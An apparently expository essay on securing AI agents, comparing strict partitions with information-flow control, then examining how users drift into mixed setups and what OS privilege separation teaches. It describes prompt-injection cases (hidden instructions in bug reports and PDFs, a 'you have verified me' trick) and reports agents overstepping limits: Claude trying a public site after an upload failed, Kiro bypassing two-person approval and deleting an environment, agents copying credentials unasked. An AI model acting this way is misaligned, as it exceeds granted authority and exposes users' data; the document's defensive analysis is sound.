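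Hostile content can sway an agent's judgement without containing any instruction, and neither approach protects against this, as *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out.

### What has to be correct

A labelled agent relies on many more components than a partition, which relies on a firewall, file permissions and separate accounts. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent's code must pass a compiler's checks before it runs, so the user has to trust the compiler, a library that controls access, and the software that runs the code. *APPA* requires trust in its monitor, a description of what each tool does, and every program that may clean or relabel data. Zhou and Zhang add that a limit on who may receive a document must also apply to any agent that takes over part of the job.

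A correct tracker with an incomplete policy can still let attacks through. *APPA* reports a test on 20 kinds of office job in which 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against agents using FIDES's labels, and none succeeded against agents using APPA. The FIDES policies left out several rules the jobs needed, such as one on the exact recipient of a document. APPA's developers wrote those policies, so the result is weak evidence of which system is better.

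Fine-grained languages are also harder to prove secure. Vassena and colleagues' security proofs for fine-grained languages were 43% to 74% longer than those for coarse-grained ones.

Partitions can also have gaps. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. One product fixed bugs in code on GitHub and ran in a container. A bug report with hidden instructions made the agent connect to an outside server, which let the researchers run commands in the container. From there they could reach copies of code from other repositories. The container had no effective limit on outbound traffic, and the developers had assumed that their existing cloud setup was secure enough.

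### Six jobs under each approach

The table applies the rules of both approaches to six ordinary jobs. It assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody loosens the partition.

| Job | Strict partition | IFC inside one agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise private mail | Works in private mode, on saved copies | Works, since only the user receives the summary | Partition |
| Research a topic | Works in internet mode | Works, unless the agent must fix its whole plan in advance | Partition |
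| Compare the mortgage offer with published rates and write to the broker | Works, but the woman moves the rates across and sends the letter | Works in one session if the broker is a permitted reader | IFC, if the job recurs |
| Fix a bug using production data and web search | Stops when the data determines the search, unless a person retypes the error message | Stops at the same search and asks a person to approve it | IFC, narrowly |
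| Book travel | Internet mode finds the trip; the user enters her details and pays | The agent books once the user approves the payment | IFC |
| Answer a stranger's email | Private mode drafts; the user sends | Sends replies based on public facts, asks before using private ones | IFC |

Without help from the user, the partition finishes two of the six jobs, while the labelled agent finishes three and also handles the easy replies to strangers.

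Research suits internet mode because the agent has no secrets to leak there. It can follow links and learn from a page how to use a service. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this as useful work that a ban on following instructions in web pages might prevent.

The bug is hard to handle with either approach. The search provider isn't a permitted reader of production data, so the search fails the flow check. The search would pass the trust check if nothing untrusted had influenced the agent, but production records usually contain text that customers typed. Someone has to decide that the error message is safe to send.

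Replying safely to strangers requires verifying who is writing. Dongol models a support desk where a quarantined model judges whether an email contains the customer's credential. A stranger writes "you have verified me", the model accepts this, and the desk sends him the order details. The remedy is to have the model only extract the credential and let ordinary code compare it with the record. A similar attack worked in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with prompts, where typing "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts. Dongol selected those accounts because their defenses failed, so they don't indicate how common the weakness is.

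Benchmarks can overstate or understate how many jobs an agent can still do under a defence. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well by shutting out content the agent reads, on tests whose prompts already spell out the whole task. Those defences fail at jobs where the agent has to act on what it finds. Kolluri and colleagues see the opposite bias in comparisons of labelled and unprotected agents. The labelled agent gets credit only for tasks it finishes without approvals, while the unprotected one is in effect allowed unlimited approvals. On AgentDojo, basic labels cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

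### Who writes the rules

A partition's policy fits in one sentence, but its owner has to apply it again whenever she adds a tool or an account. An agent under information-flow control needs a label for every data source and a rule for every tool, and someone has to revise them when circumstances change, such as when a broker moves to another firm.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested in August how well people without professional software backgrounds control an agent with permission rules they set themselves. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach: they went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. In a second group, a model let some actions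 through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
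| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve everything, and 14.5 points less than those with a model's help. The 14.5-point difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, along with 11 actions the task required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information. That rule would not have blocked any required action, because no task that day required private information, but participants couldn't have known that in advance.

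The scripted day had no real consequences, and the agent overreached without any prompt injection. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The four categories were much cruder than IFC labels, and finer rules might have led fewer people to choose "ask". Still, the study supports partition on this point, because a partition works like a "never" rule that the user doesn't have to come up with.

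Professional developers also make mistakes when writing rules. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing product whose developers had based its list of allowed commands on those the agent often used in benchmark tests. The list included `find`, which can start other programs. The developers had banned one `find` option that does this but overlooked another.

Eykholt and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, whose allowlists apply at four levels: the whole installation, the agent, the session and the tool. The rules for which level takes precedence are complicated, so a user can easily write a permission that doesn't do what she intended. An automatic audit may miss the error because it can't compare the permission with her intent. The analysis covers OpenClaw's design as of February 2026 and doesn't include a count of users who got their settings wrong.

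Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose to build the policy from the user's answers, so that she never has to write it all at once. Their program, ConLeash, describes each tool call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. These descriptions form a lattice, and a call runs without a question if it lies within a boundary the user has already allowed:

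new call ⊑ allowed boundary

When the agent wants to search a sales file, the user can allow it to search only that file or the whole sales folder. The agent can then search whatever she allowed without asking again, but it must ask before searching her home folder. She can also state a rule in plain words, such as "never send files from outside the project to outsiders", and no later permission overrides it.

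On 984 test traces, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking the user and caught 99.4% of those that crossed a boundary. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 crossings. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the ordinary interface, and 15 preferred ConLeash. This partly answers Yan's finding, since people do seem willing to make lasting decisions if the options are narrow enough. Their preference for ConLeash is weaker evidence, because Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

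### How a failure shows

The user can test a partition without an attacker or any knowledge of language models. She tells the agent in private mode to load a web page and the one in internet mode to open the mortgage offer. If either succeeds, the partition isn't working. But she will only test the routes she thinks of, and may forget the synced folder.

A wrong label usually goes unnoticed. For example, the agent may send a payslip to someone who shouldn't have it, and the check passes. When labels are too strict, the user sees a refusal but can't easily tell whether the software has stopped an attack or misjudged a harmless email. Labelled systems do keep better records than a firewall, whose log shows only that there was an attempt to send something out. IntentCap, a prototype that checks where each part of a tool call came from, logs the source of every value it accepts or refuses, which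 makes it possible to reconstruct a leak afterwards.

### The best case for each

The best argument for partition is that it relies on a coarse rule anyone can check quickly, which is whether the machine with the private files can reach the internet. The answer stays the same when an attacker finds a new wording or the company switches to a new model. An overly strict partition causes some inconvenience, whereas in information-flow control a single label that is too lax can expose the user's data.

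Defenders of fine-grained control reply that people will evade a rule that blocks ordinary work. If the woman's letter has to go out by noon, she may open the offer in the internet agent, and the partition no longer protects it. She would have no reason to do this if a labelled agent could send the letter.

Advocates of information-flow control can also point to attacks that partition doesn't address. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for tables from two PDFs and a note about them in a particular code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted sites doesn't help, because the agent needs access to the site whichever repository it uses. A rule that a PDF may never supply the repository's name would help.

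Zheng and colleagues built IntentCap, which enforces rules of this kind. It accepted nothing unsafe among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from benchmarks. When they merged its four kinds of source into one trusted context, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused (3,593 of 3,823). They have not tested it against attackers who adapt to it. *ChainCaps* (2026) makes a related point about secrecy, that a user may be willing to show a value on one screen or send it to one address but nowhere else. In a replay study, tracking those permitted destinations blocked substantially more traces than a single secrecy label did.

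### Combining the two

The two approaches can be used together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that labels and policy checks must be combined with isolation and privilege separation. Eykholt and colleagues likewise recommend both strict egress limits and detailed rules for each tool.

The simplest hybrid partitions off the most sensitive data and uses information-flow control for the rest. The woman might keep her tax returns, medical letters and passwords in private mode, and let a labelled agent handle the mortgage offer and her correspondence with the broker. If a label is wrong, the offer may leak, but her tax returns will not. This works only if the labelled agent has no route into private mode, not even a tool for sending it questions.

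*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* separates two models. It treats the planning model, which runs in the cloud, as potentially hostile. An optional local model can process the classified files, while the compiler checks that the planner's code can't access their contents. Users also don't have to trust the cloud provider with the files, which neither a simple partition nor ordinary labels can achieve.

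A partition can also be temporary. In *APPA*, an agent that wants to read a suspicious page starts a copy of itself, which inherits its labels. The copy reads the page and returns a form with restricted fields, like those used for hand-offs. The software then discards the copy and everything it read. The original agent's labels stay unchanged only if the policy's author has decided to trust such answers. On the test with 20 kinds of office job, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its tasks with the full system and 56.5% without these copies. No attack succeeded in either setup.

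Partition is the better choice for users who have no one to maintain labels, whose jobs mostly need either private data or the internet but not both, or whose data would do lasting harm if it leaked. It also suits new tools whose behaviour nobody has described yet. Information-flow control (IFC) is better for an organisation that runs the same mixed jobs every day, knows in advance who may receive what, and employs people to keep the rules up to date. Only IFC helps when the main danger is a wrong payment rather than a leak. A company with both kinds of work can start with partition and move a job to IFC once it has written and tested the rules for that job.

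## How users drift into mixed setups

The comparison of six jobs was based on a partition that nobody loosens. But the woman with the mortgage will eventually find that one of her two agents can't do something she needs done that afternoon. She changes a setting to get the job done, then leaves it changed. **Drift** is the gradual change of a separated setup into a mixed one through small steps that are each reasonable. Many of these steps create a **bridge**, a connection between the modes that was not part of the design.

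A single bridge can be enough, because private mode lacks only a way out and internet mode lacks only something worth stealing.

### Six routes

Users can easily give an internet agent lasting access to private data by leaving a connector in place after its task is done. In March the woman connects her email to the internet agent so that it can find a surveyor's address in her inbox, which takes ten minutes. In June the connector is still there, and the agent can read the emails her lender has been sending. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on measuring leftover permissions, uses the term "privilege creep" for access that was once justified and remains available after its last use. Checking each tool call doesn't reveal it, because every call so far may have been proper. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions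 but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire. Unused access also causes no inconvenience that would prompt someone to remove it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held.

Connecting two systems used to require an engineer, who read the specifications and thought about security before writing the connection. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, argue that MCP, a common standard for plugging tools into agents, lets ordinary users connect systems without that review. Their example is a product manager who connects a data warehouse, two task trackers, email and a customer-support system to one agent for convenience. Nobody has traced how data moves between these systems, and any customer can put text in front of the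 agent by writing a support ticket.

Users usually create a standing "always allow" rule to stop being asked for approval. The security company UpGuard (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions. The offer often covers the command with any arguments, because a rule for one exact command would hardly ever apply again. Someone who has approved `curl` several times to fetch a page may end up allowing it for every address, and `curl` can also upload files. Inside a sealed private mode, the firewall would still stop the upload, but if something else opens the firewall, the agent can upload files without asking. According to Anthropic, auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

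Saved approvals can also leak data by themselves. If an approved command contained a password, the saved rule contains it too. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Developers had included their Claude Code settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files held credentials. One rule contained a username, password and email address in plain text.

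The woman gets tired of moving the file of rates across by hand, so she lets both agents open one shared folder. An ordinary shared folder also lets data move the other way. When the private agent saves its comparison next to the rates, the internet agent can read the loan amount there. She may miss this risk because the rates are allowed into private mode. A shared memory has the same effect but is harder to notice, since the user may never look at what it holds.

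Users tend to loosen egress limits while trying to fix something. A user who suspects the firewall opens it to test whether it is the cause. If the job then works, she has no reason to touch the setting again. If it doesn't, she moves on to the next possible cause with the firewall still open. Lockdown Mode's per-chat switch makes the same shortcut easy.

An update can create a bridge without the user doing anything, by adding tools or changing ones she has already approved. Even a company that limits which MCP servers (the programs that supply an agent's tools) its staff may load may miss some. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that an administrator can set this limit, but that it doesn't cover the connectors that Anthropic's desktop app brings into local sessions. The administrator has to control those from a different settings page. New tools are also more likely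 to change outside systems than they once were. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that make such changes rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Lastly, the agent may get around the separation on its own. Developers want agents to try something else when a step fails, and a refused connection looks like any other failure. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, which no attacker had prompted. If the partition is complete, the agent's other attempts will fail too, but if the user has forgotten a connection between the two sides, the agent may find it before she does.

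### Two assistants and one repository

*Syncing Two AI Assistants Without Letting Them See Each Other* (VanZile, September 2026) describes how Hank VanZile, a director at the software company Tag1, ran two AI agents with a wall between them. Both were copies of Jesse, an assistant written by Tag1's chief executive. One ran on his work laptop under the company's Claude account. The other ran on his MacBook at home under his own account, and its notes included mortgage research and his parents' medical affairs. VanZile's wall separated work from home, so both agents held private data, but he faced the same pressures that a user of private and internet modes would.

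He wanted to share two things between his home and work machines. The first was a set of guideline files, in which he had told Jesse over several months how to cite research, how his writing should sound and how to lay out a morning briefing. He wanted a correction made on either machine to appear on the other automatically. The second was his personal appointments, so that his work schedule would show when he was busy. These would be sent only from home to work, in a short file with entries such as "Call with bank, 2:00".

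Jesse first proposed a shared directory on disk that both sets of notes would link to. VanZile refused because he did not want the two machines to depend on each other's files, and chose a small private GitHub repository instead. Only the guideline files listed in a manifest may sync.

Then the home assistant's first morning routine failed with a file error. Jesse blamed the network and directed him to a settings page that didn't exist. The cause was iCloud, which manages the folder where he kept his notes and interferes with programs that read a repository's internal files. He tried moving the repository out of the folder and linking back to it, but the assistant could access only the folder itself from its sandbox. Finally he had the assistant download a fresh copy of the repository into temporary storage at the start of each session.

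That failed because the sandbox's proxy refused connections to GitHub. VanZile found the egress settings and added GitHub's subdomains, then its main domain, and then, in frustration, allowed all domains. None of these changes helped, because the settings take effect only after the app restarts, which wasn't shown anywhere on the screen. He restarted it, gave the assistant a GitHub access token, and had the system working some time after 11pm.

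| Decision | Effect on the wall |
|---|---|
| Separate machines, accounts and sync services | Stronger: neither assistant can open the other's notes |
| A repository instead of a shared directory | Stronger: no common disk, and a record of every change |
| A manifest of files that may sync | Stronger: a new file stays put unless he lists it |
| Guidelines sync both ways automatically | Weaker: text changed on one side becomes instructions on the other |
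| A daily file of appointments for the work side | Weaker by design: some personal facts reach the work account, but no work data comes back this way |
| A GitHub token for the home assistant | Weaker: the assistant with the medical notes can write to an outside service |
| Egress open to all domains | Weaker: the sandbox no longer limits where those notes could go |

The egress setting is the clearest case of drift. The repair probably needed only the entry for GitHub's main domain and a restart, not access to every server. VanZile doesn't mention narrowing the setting again. If he left it open, the home assistant had private notes, a calendar that other people can send invitations to, and a way to reach any server.

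The two-way guidelines are easier to overlook and may matter more. The manifest controls which files cross but not what is in them. An assistant treats its guidelines as its owner's wishes, so if a poisoned web page got the home assistant to add a line to one of them, the work assistant would follow it too. Jesse commits the changes itself, and VanZile never has to read them. The repository's history would help him find such a line afterwards.

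VanZile reports no leak, and much of his design was better than what most people would build. He writes that "nothing personal ever lands on the work account", but his work schedule shows "Dad appointment at 3:15". He evidently means nothing he would mind a colleague seeing. That standard is fair but looser than the one he states, and the home assistant applies it every weekday morning when it writes the file.

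### What the settings data measure

The statistics on how users loosen an agent's permissions are better, but they come mostly from Claude Code and don't count mixed setups. A user who allows every shell command inside a sealed container can still keep her private data separate from the internet, while one who approves each action by hand may be using an agent with access to both.

Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't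 ask again" for shell commands.

UpGuard examined the rules in 18,470 settings files that developers had left in public repositories. It found that 21.3% allowed `curl` with any arguments and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files, while only 1.1% forbade anything. People who publish their settings may be more careless than average, but the gap is very large, and the program itself offers to write permissive rules.

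Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in, and notes that some users were only adjusting a cautious default to their taste. Watching and stepping in is a reasonable way to supervise code, where a bad edit can be undone, but it works poorly for secrets because a file can't be recalled once the agent has sent it.

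Users' own accounts support the idea that attention wears off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

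Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That makes sense if they are worried about damage, but in a partitioned setup, the internet agent must not have even read access to private folders. Most respondents (82.2%) were also more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. A partition is such an environment, so having one may make users more willing to approve a request that breaches it.

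### Closer evidence, and some that points the other way

Nobody seems to have tracked separated setups over time to see how many became mixed. The closest data is on people who switch between work and personal AI accounts. Netskope, a company that monitors corporate network traffic, reported in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that the share of AI users who switch between the two had grown from 4% to 9% in a year. In Europe it grew from 7% to 15%, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*.

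Switching between accounts is common, but people with company accounts were no more likely to do it at the end of the year than at the start. Globally, the share of AI users who switched rose from 4% to 9%. That looks like drift, but only people with a company account can switch, and their share of AI users rose from 25% to 62%. Among them, the proportion who switched was 16% at the start of the year (4/25) and about 15% at the end (9/62). In Europe, it was 25% and 21%. The data don't show what anyone carried across, and most of the use was probably chat rather than agents.

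Separated setups are rare. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, 98 of which had access to private data, took in untrusted content and could act externally. A user who wants a partition therefore has to remove abilities from nearly every product she installs. When she later gives one back, she is restoring the vendor's default, so the restriction can easily seem like the unusual choice.

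Collections of incidents show that extended access has caused harm, but they don't show how often it does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 reported failures and found 44 in which authority granted for one purpose had spread to others. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a production change. It deleted and rebuilt an environment and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another, Microsoft Copilot kept returning copies of code from repositories after their owners had made them private. More than 20,000 repositories were affected.

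A study of OpenClaw users gives some reason to expect less drift. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by what mattered to the writer. Users who were concerned about what the agent could access described limiting its access when they installed it, not during a task. One had put the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't access his files. If most people set these limits once and don't change them, a partition should last as long as the installation.

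In the same study, Ma and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. In posts about what the agent could do on its own, users "kept widening what the agent could touch". One user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. Both findings come from close reading of small samples, with 20 excerpts for each combination of topic and outcome. Because the researchers analyzed posts rather than users, the study doesn't show whether the cautious installers and the people adding debit cards are different users or the same ones some months apart. Posts about what agents can do also come from enthusiasts, who have a reason to report each new ability. At most, the study shows that some people who run their own agents set limits at the start and some loosen them later.

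### Secrets that move without an attacker

Drift is more serious if agents move private data out of where the user put it even when nobody is trying to steal it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MCPHunt*. They planted made-up credentials with recognisable values in files, databases and web pages, gave an agent ordinary office and programming tasks, and searched its later tool calls for the same strings. All the tools were trustworthy and there was no prompt injection.

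Some tasks, such as moving a project to a new directory, required copying everything, including the credentials. Others asked for a summary, a report or a script, which the agent could have written without the credentials. It included them anyway in 11.5% of the runs with GPT-5.2, the lowest rate among the five models, and in 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest. MiniMax-M2.7 also completed the most work, so a user who judged the models by that would have preferred it.

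Whether credentials crossed depended more on what the agent was doing than on which model it used. When the agent saved material from a web page, such as an administrator's control panel, to a local file or database, credentials crossed in 66.7% to 92.3% of runs, depending on the model. When it merely worked near secrets, for instance while writing tests, credentials almost never crossed. A short reminder about privacy helped little or not at all. Detailed instructions with examples cut the avoidable cases from 13.9% to 0.3% for GPT-5.4. With MiniMax-M2.7, the same instructions reduced crossings from 50.9% to 26.9% of all the risky tasks.

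In these crossings, data moved from one tool or location to another, but didn't necessarily reach an outsider. The tasks were synthetic, and newer models have since overtaken all five models. On the other hand, Li and colleagues searched only for exact strings, so they missed any secret the agent had reworded.

For a partition, the result means that a folder's contents change while its permissions stay the same. The woman might share a folder called "Reports" with the internet agent because it contained nothing sensitive when she checked. Six weeks later, the private agent has written a dozen reports there, and one may contain an account number that nobody asked for.

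### Why careful people drift

Researchers in other fields have explained how competent people depart from safety rules they agree with. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. He uses the term "practical drift" for the way each unit gradually replaces the written procedure with a local routine that suits its own work. Each group relied on the others to follow rules that were no longer in use. Helicopter crews had become used to entering the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it, while the fighter pilots' orders led them to expect no friendly aircraft there before them.

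A single user with two agents can drift into a mixed setup. Suppose that in spring she gives the private agent outbound network access to fix a fault, and thinks this is harmless because the agent reads only her own papers. In autumn she starts saving web pages to the agent's folder, and thinks this is harmless because the agent can't send data out. Each decision would be sound if the other restriction were still in place.

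Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, the engineers and their managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies have come to trust the unreliable output of language models because nothing terrible has happened yet, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Users of a mixed setup get even less warning than the shuttle engineers, who had scorched seals to examine. If the mortgage offer leaks, the letter to the broker still arrives, so the user may see no sign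 that anything went wrong.

Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham proposed a more economic explanation, the compliance budget, in 2008, drawing on interviews with employees about security rules at work. They argued that people will put up with only a limited amount of effort that benefits their employer more than themselves. Each password change or blocked website uses up some of that tolerance, and when it runs out they take shortcuts, even with rules they think sensible. Every hand-off across a partition takes effort, so on this account a user who moves files across ten times a day should abandon the partition sooner than one who does it once a week.

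Drift should increase with the amount of friction if the budget matters most, and with the length of time without an incident if normalisation does, even for someone the partition hardly bothers. Anthropic's February figures, which show approvals falling gradually over hundreds of sessions, are compatible with both explanations. They are also compatible with a more charitable one, that users correctly learned that the agent seldom makes mistakes. Their experience is good evidence of the agent's competence at ordinary work, but almost no evidence of how it would respond to an attack they have never encountered.

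### How fast small chances add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a user has the same 2% chance every week of creating a bridge and never removing it. The share of setups without a bridge after *n* weeks is then 0.98^*n*. Half the setups have a bridge by the 35th week, and about 35% are still without one after a year (0.98^52).

| Weekly chance of a lasting bridge | Intact after six months | Intact after a year |
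|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 77% |
| 1% | 77% | 59% |
| 2% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 26% | 7% |

Even a careful user could have a 2% chance of creating a lasting bridge in a given week. If each of the six routes independently had a 1 in 300 chance of producing one that week, the combined chance would be just under 2%. Each route would produce a lasting bridge only about once in six years, so someone who considered the routes one at a time could reasonably dismiss them all.

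Anthropic's settings data show a similar pace for a related habit, the use of shell allow-rules. In June, 50.5% of users had no such rule, and that share was falling by about five percentage points every five weeks, which is roughly 2% of the remaining users per week. This is a net figure for a changing population, and an allow-rule is not a bridge, but it does suggest that a habit can spread through a user base at this speed.

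Real users also differ. If half of them had a 0.5% weekly chance of drifting into a mixed setup and the other half had a 3.5% chance, the average would still be 2% at the start, but 46% of the setups would stay separated for the year instead of 35%. Most of these would belong to the careful half, so a survey of year-old partitions would make them look more durable than they are for a typical beginner.

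## What privilege separation in operating systems shows

The user in those estimates maintains her partition herself, and each week she might undo it. By contrast, developers build most of the boundaries inside a computer into the operating system, the browser or the server software, and the people who depend on them never see a setting. These built-in boundaries have a long and mostly good record. Boundaries that users have to operate have done worse, although there is much less evidence about them.

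### OpenSSH's monitor and child

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server accepts connections from anyone on the internet. It also needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything, to check passwords and open sessions. In early versions a single process did both, so one programming error in the code that read network traffic could give a stranger the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split it:

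1. When a connection arrives, the server starts a process with full powers, called the monitor.
2. The monitor starts a child process, confines it to an empty directory and removes its powers. The child handles all the network traffic.
3. When the child needs something that requires special powers, it sends the monitor a request from a short list. The monitor checks the request, does the work and returns the result.
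4. The list changes as the login proceeds. The child can't ask about a password, for example, before the monitor has checked the user name. If the child makes a request that isn't allowed at that point, the monitor shuts down.
5. After a successful login, the monitor replaces the child with a new one that has the user's own powers and no others.

| What the child needs | What the monitor returns | What the child never gets |
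|---|---|---|
| Proof that the visitor has reached the right server | A signature | The server's private key |
| To know whether a user name may log in | Yes or no | The password database |
| To check a password | Yes or no | The password database |
| A terminal for the logged-in user | One open terminal | The power to create terminals |

The child process is much like an agent in internet mode, since it communicates with everyone and holds no secrets. The monitor process is like an agent in private mode with a very narrow hand-off.

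The split removed special privileges from 67.7% of OpenSSH's code, counting outside libraries. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference within the measurement error. They also examined five security holes in OpenSSH and the libraries it used. Three had let a stranger become superuser, and two had let an ordinary logged-in user do so. With the split, none of the five gave anyone superuser privileges, and some were discovered only after the split was in place.

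That last detail is the best evidence for the design, because nobody could have tailored it to bugs they didn't know about. The paper's estimate that two thirds of future bugs would be contained is less reliable, since it assumes bugs are spread evenly through the code. In 2024 the security company Qualys found a bug in the privileged part that let strangers take over some Linux servers without logging in.

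At first, administrators could turn the separation off. An older copy of OpenSSH's notes describes it as enabled by default, but according to later notes it "is now mandatory". The developers could remove the option because the separation had no effect that users would notice. A user with two separate agents, however, notices the separation every time she moves a file between them.

### Bernstein's objection

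The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s because he was sick of the security holes in its main rival, Sendmail. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to find a security hole in qmail, and after ten years nobody had claimed the money. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) attributed this record to having little code and few bugs. Parts of qmail ran as separate processes under separate accounts, but he gave that separation none of the credit and called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong".

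His example is the part of the Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the disk, but an attacker could still use a bug to take it over, feed the browser false addresses and steal the user's web connections. The bug therefore needed fixing just as much as it had before the confinement.

Bernstein cares about how much code the user has to trust. He calls code untrusted only if it can't violate the user's security requirements, however badly it behaves. A program that converts a picture from one format to another can meet that standard if it has no access to files or the network. An attacker who takes it over with a malicious picture can make it produce a wrong image, but he could have done that by sending a different picture.

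Private mode meets this standard for keeping the mortgage offer off the internet, but not for keeping the letter accurate or the folder undamaged. Bernstein also warned that enforcement by the operating system becomes "meaningless as soon as one program handles data from more than one source". An agent that reads both the broker's emails and the lender's file is such a program.

Bernstein went too far in dismissing least privilege altogether, as a later attack on qmail showed. In 2020 Qualys built a working remote attack from a flaw that another researcher had reported in 2005 and Bernstein had considered harmless. The attack could run commands as almost any user but not as the superuser, because the vulnerable program didn't have superuser powers. That was still a disaster for anyone whose mail was on the machine. Separation limited the damage, but it protected only what was on the other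 side of the boundary from the vulnerable program.

### Chromium's sandbox and Site Isolation

Bernstein complained that nothing stopped one web page in a browser from stealing another page's data. Google's Chrome, released the following year, ran pages in sandboxed processes called renderers. This protected the computer's files, but one renderer could hold pages from several sites, so an attacker's page could load a bank's page in a frame and then use a bug in the renderer to read it.

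Chrome's Site Isolation limits each renderer process to pages from one site. A more privileged browser process holds the cookies and saved passwords and does not send a renderer any that belong to other sites. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Site Isolation has been on by default for all sites on desktop since Chrome 67, and on Android since Chrome 77 for sites the user logs in to.

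It was a huge job. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, put the implementation at almost 450,000 lines of code. They measured the cost among Chrome's own users on Windows:

| Measure | Change with Site Isolation |
|---|---|
| Number of renderer processes | 44% to 51% more |
| Total memory | 9% to 13% more |
| Time until a page first shows content | At most 2.25% longer |
| The same, after pressing back or forward | 7% to 28% longer |

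Site Isolation blocks most bugs that let one site read another's pages, which had been common. Reis and colleagues counted 94 of them between 2014 and 2018. Chrome received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before Site Isolation launched and two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation made harmless on desktops. Those numbers are small, but the other reports from the same period show that researchers had moved on to what Site Isolation left unprotected and to the code that assigns sites to processes. Fourteen bugs exposed images or media from other sites, which Site Isolation doesn't protect, five leaked information through timing, and others tricked the browser into putting two sites in the same process.

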